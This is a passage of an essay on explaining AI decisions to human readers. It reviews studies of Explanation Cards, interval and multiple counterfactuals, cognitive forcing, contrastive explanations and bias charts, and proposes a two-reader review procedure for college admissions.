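The explanation that she would have got in with a 1230 is still correct. But if she studied hard, retook the test and got 1300, the college would reject her again, because with her grades it rejects any score from 1250 to 1330.

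The advice also fails for a very similar applicant. With an SAT of 1220 and the same GPA, she scores 0.798, so the college rejects her too. Raising her SAT by 30 points to 1250 would lower her score to 0.769, although raising it by 10 would have been enough to get her admitted.

### What an Explanation Card contains

Readers can't tell from a counterfactual whether the model behaves like this, but the company that provides the model can check. The paper proposes that providers do so and print the results in ordinary language on an Explanation Card. In its notation, f is the model's score, t is the cut-off, x₀ is the applicant and x_C is the counterfactual. The card depends on three properties:

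- **Stability of the counterfactual.** There is a box around x_C, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which every case scores at least t.
- **Monotonicity.** Increasing a given feature by any amount, from any case in the box, keeps the score at or above t.
- **Stability around the input.** There is a box around x₀ in which every case x satisfies f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)). The model rejects all these applicants and would accept each of them after the same change.

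For the college applicant, one box around the counterfactual covers SAT scores of 1230 and 1240 with a GPA of 3.4 or more. Raising the SAT score further can hurt, although raising the GPA never does. The same thirty-point increase in SAT score would also have worked for applicants with an SAT of 1200 or 1210 and a GPA from 3.40 to 3.46. A card for her could state that she would have got in with a 1230 or a 1240, that a score from 1250 to 1330 would not have been enough with her present grades, and that the thirty-point figure applies only to that narrow group of applicants.

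The paper's own loan card uses German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. This works as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. According to the card, the same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. The age limit could be useful to a supervisor because it suggests that the model may treat older applicants differently, which the counterfactual alone would not show.

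A mathematical argument also supports including such limits. The paper counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model might do in other cases. A bare counterfactual reveals the model's output for one more set of facts. For any finite sample of other applicants, and any scores they might have, some continuous function fits both those scores and that output, so the explanation doesn't narrow down their scores. Knowing that the single counterfactual is monotone in one feature doesn't help, because this covers only a line of cases, and the chance that another applicant falls on that line is zero. A box does rule something out, because it has volume and other applicants can fall inside it.

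This result assumes a reader who thinks the model could be any continuous function, but someone who knows that the college uses a weighted sum can learn a good deal from one counterfactual. The theorem also counts a box of any size as informative, even though a tiny one would be useless in practice. The card therefore gives the limits.

The researchers made both counterfactual cards from decision trees, where the boxes are easy to find. Each branch of a tree sets a limit, such as savings above 100 marks, and the limits along one path form a box. A provider with a more complicated model would need another way to find the boxes.

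Cards could also cause new misreadings. On the paper's second card, a model predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The card suggests a master's degree and 32 hours, and guarantees a high-income prediction only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's. A reader could easily conclude that a doctorate would bring back the low prediction. It might, but the model might also predict a high income in the next box, because the limit shows only where this box ends.

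The loan card first tells the applicant that the system rejected her "because you do not have savings". This wording could lead readers to infer that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones, as 61% of participants did in Xuan and colleagues' study. The card also does not warn readers against mistaking a claim about the model for a claim about the world. It is designed to address only overgeneralisation from one case, and the researchers leave testing it with users to future work.

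A card would still settle some disagreements between a decision-maker and a supervisor. The officer and the supervisor in the earlier example disagreed about whether a better-funded school would have added 60 points or only 10 to the applicant's SAT score. Under the new model, 60 more points would take her to 1260, a score at which the college rejects her. An officer who had read only that 1230 was enough would wrongly conclude that a better school would have got her in. With the card, both readers would see that she would have been rejected either way, although they would still disagree about schools.

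The paper also presents a card for SHAP, designed for a decision-maker: a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. A doctor who sees on a SHAP plot that age has higher SHAP values for older patients may infer that the model would rate a 43-year-old patient as a higher risk if he were older. For one patient in the paper, the plot suggested this, but the predicted risk fell with age, because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of his other features. The card adds two dotted lines to the plot to mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies among similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to infer what would happen at another age.

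### Ranges instead of single values

A simpler way to show that there is nothing special about an SAT score of 1230 is to give a range, such as 1230 to 1240. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* tested such interval counterfactuals on 236 people from an online work platform, who estimated Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction.

For the first 20 houses, one group saw only the model's predicted price. The other groups also saw SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed changes to the house that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. Point counterfactuals gave single values, while interval counterfactuals gave ranges that each covered a tenth of the feature's full span. The table compares each group's errors in estimating the true price with those of the group that saw no explanation.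 The differences are standardised, and negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | .163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | .079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | < .05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than people without an explanation. Intervals did only slightly better than single values, and there was no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that intervals helped more than ordinary counterfactuals, although the researchers call it clear evidence that intervals are superior.

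Participants then saw 20 more houses without the model's prediction and tried to guess it. No group was detectably better at this. The ranges seem to have helped people estimate prices when they could see the model's price, but not to have taught them how the model would price other houses. This is disappointing because the ranges ought to prevent people from overgeneralising, and for that people need to know how the model treats other cases.

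For the last 30 houses, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's. People who had seen intervals chose the model's more often than people who had seen no explanation (p < .01), but this difference disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden. Participants tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so using the model more was probably sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals help people recognise a bad prediction.

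All the participants had the same task, and nearly all had a degree, so the study didn't compare different kinds of reader. But men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, and education, age and experience with AI did not explain the difference. People given the same explanation may therefore rely on the model to different degrees.

An interval could also mislead the officer and the supervisor in a new way. The researchers fixed the width of their ranges in advance, so the decision need not change at the end of a range. Under the college's original formula, "1230 to 1330" would be correct, but any higher score would also be enough. A supervisor might read the upper figure as a limit and conclude that the college penalises very high test scores. An Explanation Card avoids this by stating whether going beyond the range is safe.

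### Several counterfactuals

Showing the officer and the supervisor both the SAT and GPA explanations would prevent disagreements that arise only because each saw a different one. It may also discourage them from assuming that the one feature an explanation mentions is the applicant's weak point.

In *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) tested this on 109 people in Paris with little or no knowledge of AI or finance. They read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw several, and a third saw several with tools that highlighted what was distinctive about each and helped people compare them.

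All three groups answered seven questions testing their understanding of the one counterfactual they had all seen. The average score was 4.16 for people who saw only that counterfactual, 5.14 for those who saw several (p = .003) and 5.0 for those who saw several and had the comparison tools (p = .01). Seeing other counterfactuals apparently helped people understand the shared one. The tools did not add to this, and on a longer test of 14 questions, people with the tools scored 9.66 and people without them scored 9.78.

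Bove also asked participants which examples they would choose to explain the rejection. With a single counterfactual, 21 of 35 people added reasons of their own, such as Swann needing a stable job or a guarantor. The number fell to 15 among people who saw several counterfactuals and to 11 among those who also had the comparison tools. This result bears most directly on divergent readings, because reasons that readers supply themselves are likely to differ from person to person. However, Bove doesn't report a significance test for it, and people with more examples to write about may have less need to add their own reasons.

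In their written answers, only 12 or 13 people in each group clearly expressed the idea that the smallest suggested changes would have led to a different prediction. Showing people several counterfactuals improved their answers to specific questions but did not increase the number who could put the main idea in their own words.

All of Bove's participants were laypeople judging an applicant's explanation. The evidence is weaker for people making decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants saw three counterfactuals for each defendant and predicted reoffending no better than people who saw only the risk score. A complete set of explanations would give the officer and the supervisor the same facts about the model, but it would not stop either from cherry-picking.

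### Letting readers choose

Readers could ask for the counterfactuals they want instead of receiving a fixed set. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did something like this when they reran the tool without a particular family member. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested whether such control helps people understand a model. They point out that earlier studies often gave people with interactive displays more information than everyone else, so the extra information, rather than the control, might have produced the benefit.

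Their participants were 64 students in technical subjects. Each had half an hour to work out how a model used five features, labelled only A to E. Only three of the features affected the outcome. Participants could select any of ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. Sliders set how readily the program would change each feature, and the lowest setting excluded a feature. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the computer changed at random, and a third controlled the sliders.

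| Who set the sliders | Test of understanding (out of 10) | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed settings) | 7.73 | 4.27 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| The computer, at random | 7.67 | 3.52 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| The participant | 7.43 | 3.05 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

Participants who controlled the settings with sliders selected cases and requested counterfactuals about twice as often as those with fixed settings, but the three groups' test scores did not differ detectably. The slider users were also more frustrated than the other two groups, and they rated their own understanding lower than people with fixed settings rated theirs. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that people with the simplest display overestimated how well they understood the model.

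The groups were small, and most people did well on the test, which left little room for improvement. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the controls might work better if users had guidance on what they can learn from each adjustment.

Letting readers control the sliders doesn't address any specific misreading, and it could make readers diverge. An officer who trusts test scores could exclude GPA and see only SAT explanations, while a supervisor who trusts grades could do the reverse. Each would then see correct counterfactuals that support their own view. The experiment couldn't test this because its features had labels like "A", about which participants had no prior beliefs.

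### What the extra detail costs

Cards, ranges and multiple counterfactuals all give people more to read. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, found that more detail can reduce an explanation's benefit. Their experiment included 1,107 riders for a large food delivery platform in China, according to their summary, *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies).

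The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo describes the scenario, in which an AI system fines a rider for a late delivery. The explanation was either factual (the delivery was late, so the rules required a fine) or counterfactual (the rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders he could deliver on time). It was also either general, describing the rule for late deliveries, or specific to the case, with details such as how late the delivery was (3 minutes and 15 seconds).

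Riders accepted the AI's decision more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was specific rather than general. But making the explanation both counterfactual and specific reduced these benefits, and a follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the pattern. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to cognitive overload. Dong-A Ilbo reports that riders who received explanations with both features resisted the decision. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, under which these riders may still have accepted the fine more readily than riders whose explanations had neither feature.

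It is hard to avoid combining personal and counterfactual information, because an ordinary counterfactual explanation is already specific to one case. The density of the message may be what causes trouble. In their summary, the researchers recommend telling a rider to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds if he wants a better rating. This message is personal and explains how to get a different outcome, but it is simple enough for a rider to take in at a red light.

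The experiment measured whether riders accepted a decision, not whether they understood it. More acceptance would be a bad result if the fine was a mistake. Riders are also in the applicant's position rather than the officer's or the supervisor's, and the study did not compare them with the managers who run the platform. The study is best read as a warning that people who are short of time may not read all of a card with four paragraphs of conditions. An officer with a hundred files to get through might skip those paragraphs, while a supervisor reviewing a single disputed file might read every line.

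### One explanation for both readers, or one for each

This difference in time and purpose is a good reason to tailor explanations to each role. An admissions officer may want to know which entries in the file to check, while a supervisor may want to know whether similar applicants got the same result. The Explanation Cards paper recommends that providers design each card around its reader's goals and background knowledge.

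But tailoring can create the disagreement it is meant to prevent. Suppose the college tells busy officers only that a score of 1230 would have been enough, and gives supervisors the full card. An officer writes in the file that a better-funded school would have added 60 points and got the applicant in. The supervisor can see that the model would also have rejected her at 1260. The officer drew a reasonable conclusion from a screen that left out this limit, but a supervisor who doesn't know what the screen showed will think the officer misread the explanation.

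One drawback of giving both readers the same explanation is that, if it misleads them in the same way, they will agree on a wrong decision and nobody will look at it again. Tailored versions might produce more disagreements, so more decisions would be reviewed. However, many of those disagreements would arise only because one reader had less information, which the college could have prevented by giving both readers the same information.

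A reasonable compromise is to give both readers the same core explanation and add to it for each role. The core would contain all the simplest counterfactuals, the limits within which they hold, and a sentence like Tešić and Hahn's explaining that the counterfactuals describe the model, not what makes a good student. The supervisor's screen could add comparisons across applicants, and the officer's could add the entries to check. Each reader should be able to open the other's screen. To keep the core short enough for the officer, the college might have to leave out counterfactuals that involve many small changes, but it would leave out the same ones for both readers.

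European law may push institutions in this direction. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The Explanation Cards paper suggests that an organisation could base its explanation to the applicant on the provider's card. The officer's and the supervisor's versions could come from the same card, so that they would state the same facts even if they differed in length and emphasis.

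None of the experiments on ranges, multiple counterfactuals or sliders tested the same explanation with people in two different roles, so the argument for a shared core is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

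## Changing how people work with the explanation

Even a well-designed explanation doesn't help an officer who accepts the model's score without reading the explanation. A college could keep the same explanation but change when staff see it and what they have to do before acting on it. It could also add a message aimed at a mistake people are known to make.

### Deciding before seeing the model's output

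A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think a case through instead of going with their first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose and a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. The usual version with AI makes people commit to an answer before they see the model's. For example, an admissions officer would write "admit" or "reject" from the file alone before seeing the score and its explanation.

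Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the original experiment with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely think about each recommendation and explanation, and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. With 199 participants, they compared three forcing designs, which included deciding before seeing the AI's advice and having to wait for it, with two ordinary displays of AI advice with explanations and a group without AI. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary displays, and it helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people rely less on the AI's correct predictions, so it may partly have made them more sceptical of the AI's advice in general.

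Later results are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomized experiment with 240 trainee teachers, supports deciding first. One group judged each teaching scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and people who judged first were less susceptible to those. But they also wrote down an answer and went through a review stage, so the order alone may not explain the difference.

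However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Interventions, not all of them forcing, improved this in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

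People in the stroke and car-price experiments also answered before seeing the AI's answer, but some still switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the results don't show whether such a group would have done worse.

Forcing people to decide before they see the explanation is meant to reduce automation bias, but it could make confirmation bias worse. An officer who has already written "reject" has an opinion to defend, and may take "thirty more SAT points" as proof that it was right. Deciding first also doesn't teach people what a counterfactual means. The judges decided before they saw the counterfactuals and still mistook the hypothetical records for real ones.

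### Answering the mistake a person is likely to make

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a person would wrongly choose and explain why the AI's choice was better. This kind of contrastive explanation compares two possible answers for the same case, while a counterfactual explanation changes the facts of the case. The two are hard to tell apart when a decision has only two outcomes.

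Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who is not very active and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. The display also included a note that many people would choose resistance training, and that resistance training may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

To model which exercise is best, the researchers fitted a formula to an exercise expert's rankings and estimated how much weight the expert gave to intensity, goals and preferences. They fitted the same kind of formula to choices that laypeople had made without help. The predicted human choice is the exercise, other than the AI's own suggestion, that scores highest with the laypeople's weights.

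To find what to explain, the system scores both exercises with the expert's weights and subtracts one exercise's score from the other's, feature by feature. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Flexibility | Muscle building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates, expert's weights | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Resistance training, expert's weights | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pilates, laypeople's weights | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
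| Resistance training, laypeople's weights | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The expert's weights favour pilates, while the laypeople's favour resistance training. With the expert's weights, pilates scores 3 points higher than resistance training on flexibility and 1 point lower on muscle building. The explanation therefore includes the muscle-building disadvantage as a concession, emphasises the flexibility advantage, and omits any feature on which the exercises tie. GPT-4, a language model, turns this into sentences.

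The final sample was 628 participants. Each solved five problems alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14. An ordinary explanation listed every reason for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one compared that choice with an alternative. For one contrastive group the alternative was the predicted human choice, and for another it was random. A third group chose first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than their own.

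| Help received | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy alone | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.32 | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with person's own choice | 0.57 | 0.43 | about 0.6 |

People who had read contrasts with the predicted choice later did better on their own than people who had read ordinary explanations (p = .02). The difference was modest, less than half a question out of five, and the test came straight after the practice. They did not do significantly better than people who had read contrasts with a random exercise (p = .09), so it is less certain that predicting the mistake mattered. Even people who had read contrasts with their own choices did not do significantly better than those who had read ordinary explanations.

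The explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked on the same problems without it. This may be partly because the researchers used the laypeople's most likely mistake as the AI's wrong suggestion and contrasted it with their second most likely one. Participants were comparing two wrong answers, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the alternative is right.

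This would need adapting for admissions, where the only alternative to "reject" is "admit", so predicting the officer's choice reveals little about why the officer disagrees. The system would instead have to predict how the officer will misread the explanation. A fixed sentence might be enough for common mistakes. For example, if readers assume that a counterfactual names the most important feature, the college could add, "This does not mean that her SAT score mattered most." Officers and supervisors may make different mistakes, though, so a system that learned only from officers could anticipate the wrong ones for supervisors.

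### Showing the model's bias at the moment of decision

A warning could also be about the model instead of the reader. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people making parole decisions a chart of an AI's possible ethnic bias. The 48 participants were laypeople in the United States, half of them African-American and half white. Each decided eight cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart, in varying order.

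The researchers built the cases from real criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They copied each record across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so that neither sex nor ethnicity was linked to reoffending. They then added names, ages and photographs.

The chart measured bias among the people the AI would refuse parole. The bias is the share of the majority group in this set who went on to reoffend, minus the share of the minority group who did. A dashed line marked the overall bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it. In a working system, software could calculate each bar by shuffling the feature's values and recording how much the bias changed. In the experiment, the researchers generated the charts from random numbers, with half showing low bias and half high. They also simulated the AI's recommendations, which were right half the time.

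Daish and colleagues measured fairness by calculating how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups of parole candidates. The bottom row of this table shows the results expected from chance alone.

| Average gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Alone, 8 cases | With recommendation, 16 cases | With bias chart, 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
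| Between ethnic groups | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected from an unbiased person | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gaps would have shrunk even if the chart had not made people fairer, because they were measured on different numbers of cases. Participants working alone judged only four candidates from each ethnic group and were right 60% of the time. At that accuracy, an unbiased person will often do better on one group by chance. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. These chance gaps get smaller as the number of cases grows. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of cases made no significant difference, but the bottom row suggests the unequal numbers could account for the whole pattern. The study is therefore very weak evidence that the chart made people fairer. The paper also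 describes the improvement over unexplained recommendations inconsistently, calling it marginal in the abstract and significant in the conclusion.

The chart did not detectably reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it (p = .305). Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

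One result looks better for the chart. On average, 45% of a participant's parole refusals were correct when working alone, 53% with recommendations and 63% with the chart. But half the candidates had reoffended, and people working alone were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The 45% average is probably low because some participants refused very few of their eight candidates, a problem that also shrinks when each participant judges more cases.

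Participants correctly identified which group the AI was biased against, if any, only 60% of the time, so many of them could not have corrected for the bias. Even someone who reads the chart correctly doesn't know whether the recommendation on the screen is biased. Such a chart may be more useful to a supervisor, because it summarises a pattern across cases that they would otherwise have to work out from the files.

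### A proposed procedure for two readers

None of these designs reveals the beliefs about causes that can lead two well-informed readers to opposite conclusions. The procedure proposed below is meant to reveal them, but nobody has tested it.

1. The officer and the supervisor receive the same file and the same explanation. The officer decides the case, but the supervisor can't yet see the decision.
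2. Each writes down, separately, what the explanation states about the model, what they think it implies about the applicant, and what they have to assume about causes to get from one to the other.
3. They exchange notes and mark the first line on which they differ.
4. The supervisor records a provisional judgement, and only then sees the officer's decision.

The notes might look like this for the rejected applicant from a poorly funded school district who needed thirty more SAT points under the college's original formula.

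| | Officer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation states | With 1230 and the same GPA, the model would have admitted her | The same |
| What it implies | A better-funded school would have got her in | A better-funded school would not have got her in |
| Assumption this needs | Better funding adds at least 30 points | Better funding adds fewer than 30 points |
| Own estimate | 60 points | 10 points |

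Without the notes, the supervisor would see a decision to admit, think it too generous, and perhaps conclude that the officer had misunderstood the explanation. The notes show that the two read the explanation the same way and disagree about schools. The notes also narrow down the evidence they need, because they only have to agree on whether the effect of funding is more or less than 30 points, not on its exact size. A study that put the effect between 35 and 50 points would settle this part of the dispute, although it would show both estimates to be wrong.

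The first line shows whether a reader has mistaken the hypothetical for fact. Such a reader will write that the applicant's SAT score is now 1230, and the other reader can correct this straight away. The judges could explain counterfactuals correctly after their training but still misread them in real use, so it makes sense to ask for this line in each case. If the readers differ on it, they can run the model or consult an Explanation Card. If they agree on every line but still want different decisions, they probably disagree about what is fair, and the college needs a policy.

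Supervisors protect their independence by writing down an estimate before they talk to the officer. Daish and colleagues cite research showing that groups can reduce social bias and make more accurate decisions, but that a close-knit group may give up precision to reach a consensus. An officer who speaks first could also persuade the supervisor before the supervisor has formed an estimate.

This may not work as neatly in practice as in the table. The officer may never have thought about school funding before seeing the question, and may invent the 60 points on the spot, so the form should allow "I don't know". It also needs to cover every route by which schooling could help, because questions about the SAT alone would miss any effect through grades. Two readers who share a mistaken belief will also write the same thing and find nothing to discuss.

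### Time, effort and dislike

People tend to dislike designs that make them think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the forcing functions that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent than those who saw an explanation before choosing (about 3.3 versus 3.7 out of 5). They also felt less connected to the AI, though they did not find the task detectably more demanding. In the parole study, the bias chart lowered usability ratings from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

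It matters if staff dislike these designs, because they can get around most of them. An officer who has to enter a decision before seeing the score can type "reject" for every applicant and change it afterwards. Those entries would be logged as independent judgements even though the officer hadn't assessed the applicants before seeing the score.

The two-reader procedure would take the most time. If each reader spends five minutes writing and another five comparing notes, each case takes 20 minutes of staff time, or about 333 hours for 1,000 applicants. The college could limit the procedure to the 50 applicants closest to the cut-off, which would take about 17 hours. Small differences in causal beliefs are most likely to affect the conclusion in these cases, but the college would miss errors about the other applicants.

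The benefits may also go to the people who need them least. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs, learned more from contrasts with the predicted choice (0.52 in the later test, compared with 0.42 for low scorers, p = .01). An officer determined to defend an opinion about tests would probably score low on open-minded thinking.

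### Whether explanation is the wrong tool

Perhaps institutions should stop relying on explanations if they need warnings, cards, forms and a second reader to be safe. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, argues that the field's problems are too deep for reform. It criticizes explanations produced after the fact for complex models and meant to give users the right amount of trust. It does not object to models simple enough to understand directly, or to tools that help developers find faults.

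They argue that an explanation faithful to a complex model is too complicated for most people, while one that people can follow leaves out or misdescribes what the model does. They also object on logical grounds to explanations that use a second, simpler model to describe the first. If the second model matches the first completely, the first was already understandable and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, someone has to explain how the two differ, which takes a third model, and so on.

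They also object that an explanation describes how a model processes information, but developers offer it to doctors and other professionals who want to know about patients and diseases. Words such as "reason" and "decision factor" encourage these readers to infer real-world causes. Tešić and Hahn's results support this objection.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that institutions verify AI systems instead. Qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system if it performed well. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. Verification would also catch some biases that explanations miss, such as the hiring assistant's preference for one gender.

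The logical argument doesn't work against counterfactual explanations, because a program finds them by running the original model and doesn't need a second one. A counterfactual is incomplete, but it can still be useful, for example by helping an officer find a mistyped grade. The more serious argument, against drawing conclusions about the world from the model, does apply to counterfactuals.

Institutions can both explain and verify an AI's output, because an explanation can make the output easier to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This supports explanations that direct people to evidence they can inspect. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays in which a quarter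 of the AI's recommendations were wrong, also supports this kind of explanation.

Certification also can't fully replace an explanation. If experts certify that the college's model is right 90% of the time, it will still be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the certificate won't identify them or help a rejected applicant find an error in her file. The comparison with medicine is less reassuring for admissions because a doctor can see whether a patient improves, while the college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

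A third option is to change what the system explains. Tim Miller, whose survey of human explanation many advocates of contrastive explanations rely on, proposes this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He objects that even cognitive forcing explains only the machine's decision, and suggests building support around the decision-maker's own hypotheses. An officer inclined to admit the applicant would ask for the evidence for and against admitting her, and could then ask the same about rejecting her. Buçinca and colleagues describe a later version in which people revise their hypotheses and see how the evidence fits. People apparently don't dislike this the way they dislike critiques given after a decision.

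Afroogh and colleagues themselves recommend forcing functions, such as asking users "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" An officer could hardly answer this about a particular applicant without some information about how the model reached its score. The researchers' case is strong against a college that treats a plausible explanation as a reason to trust its model, but much weaker against one that has already tested the model and uses explanations to decide which files to recheck.
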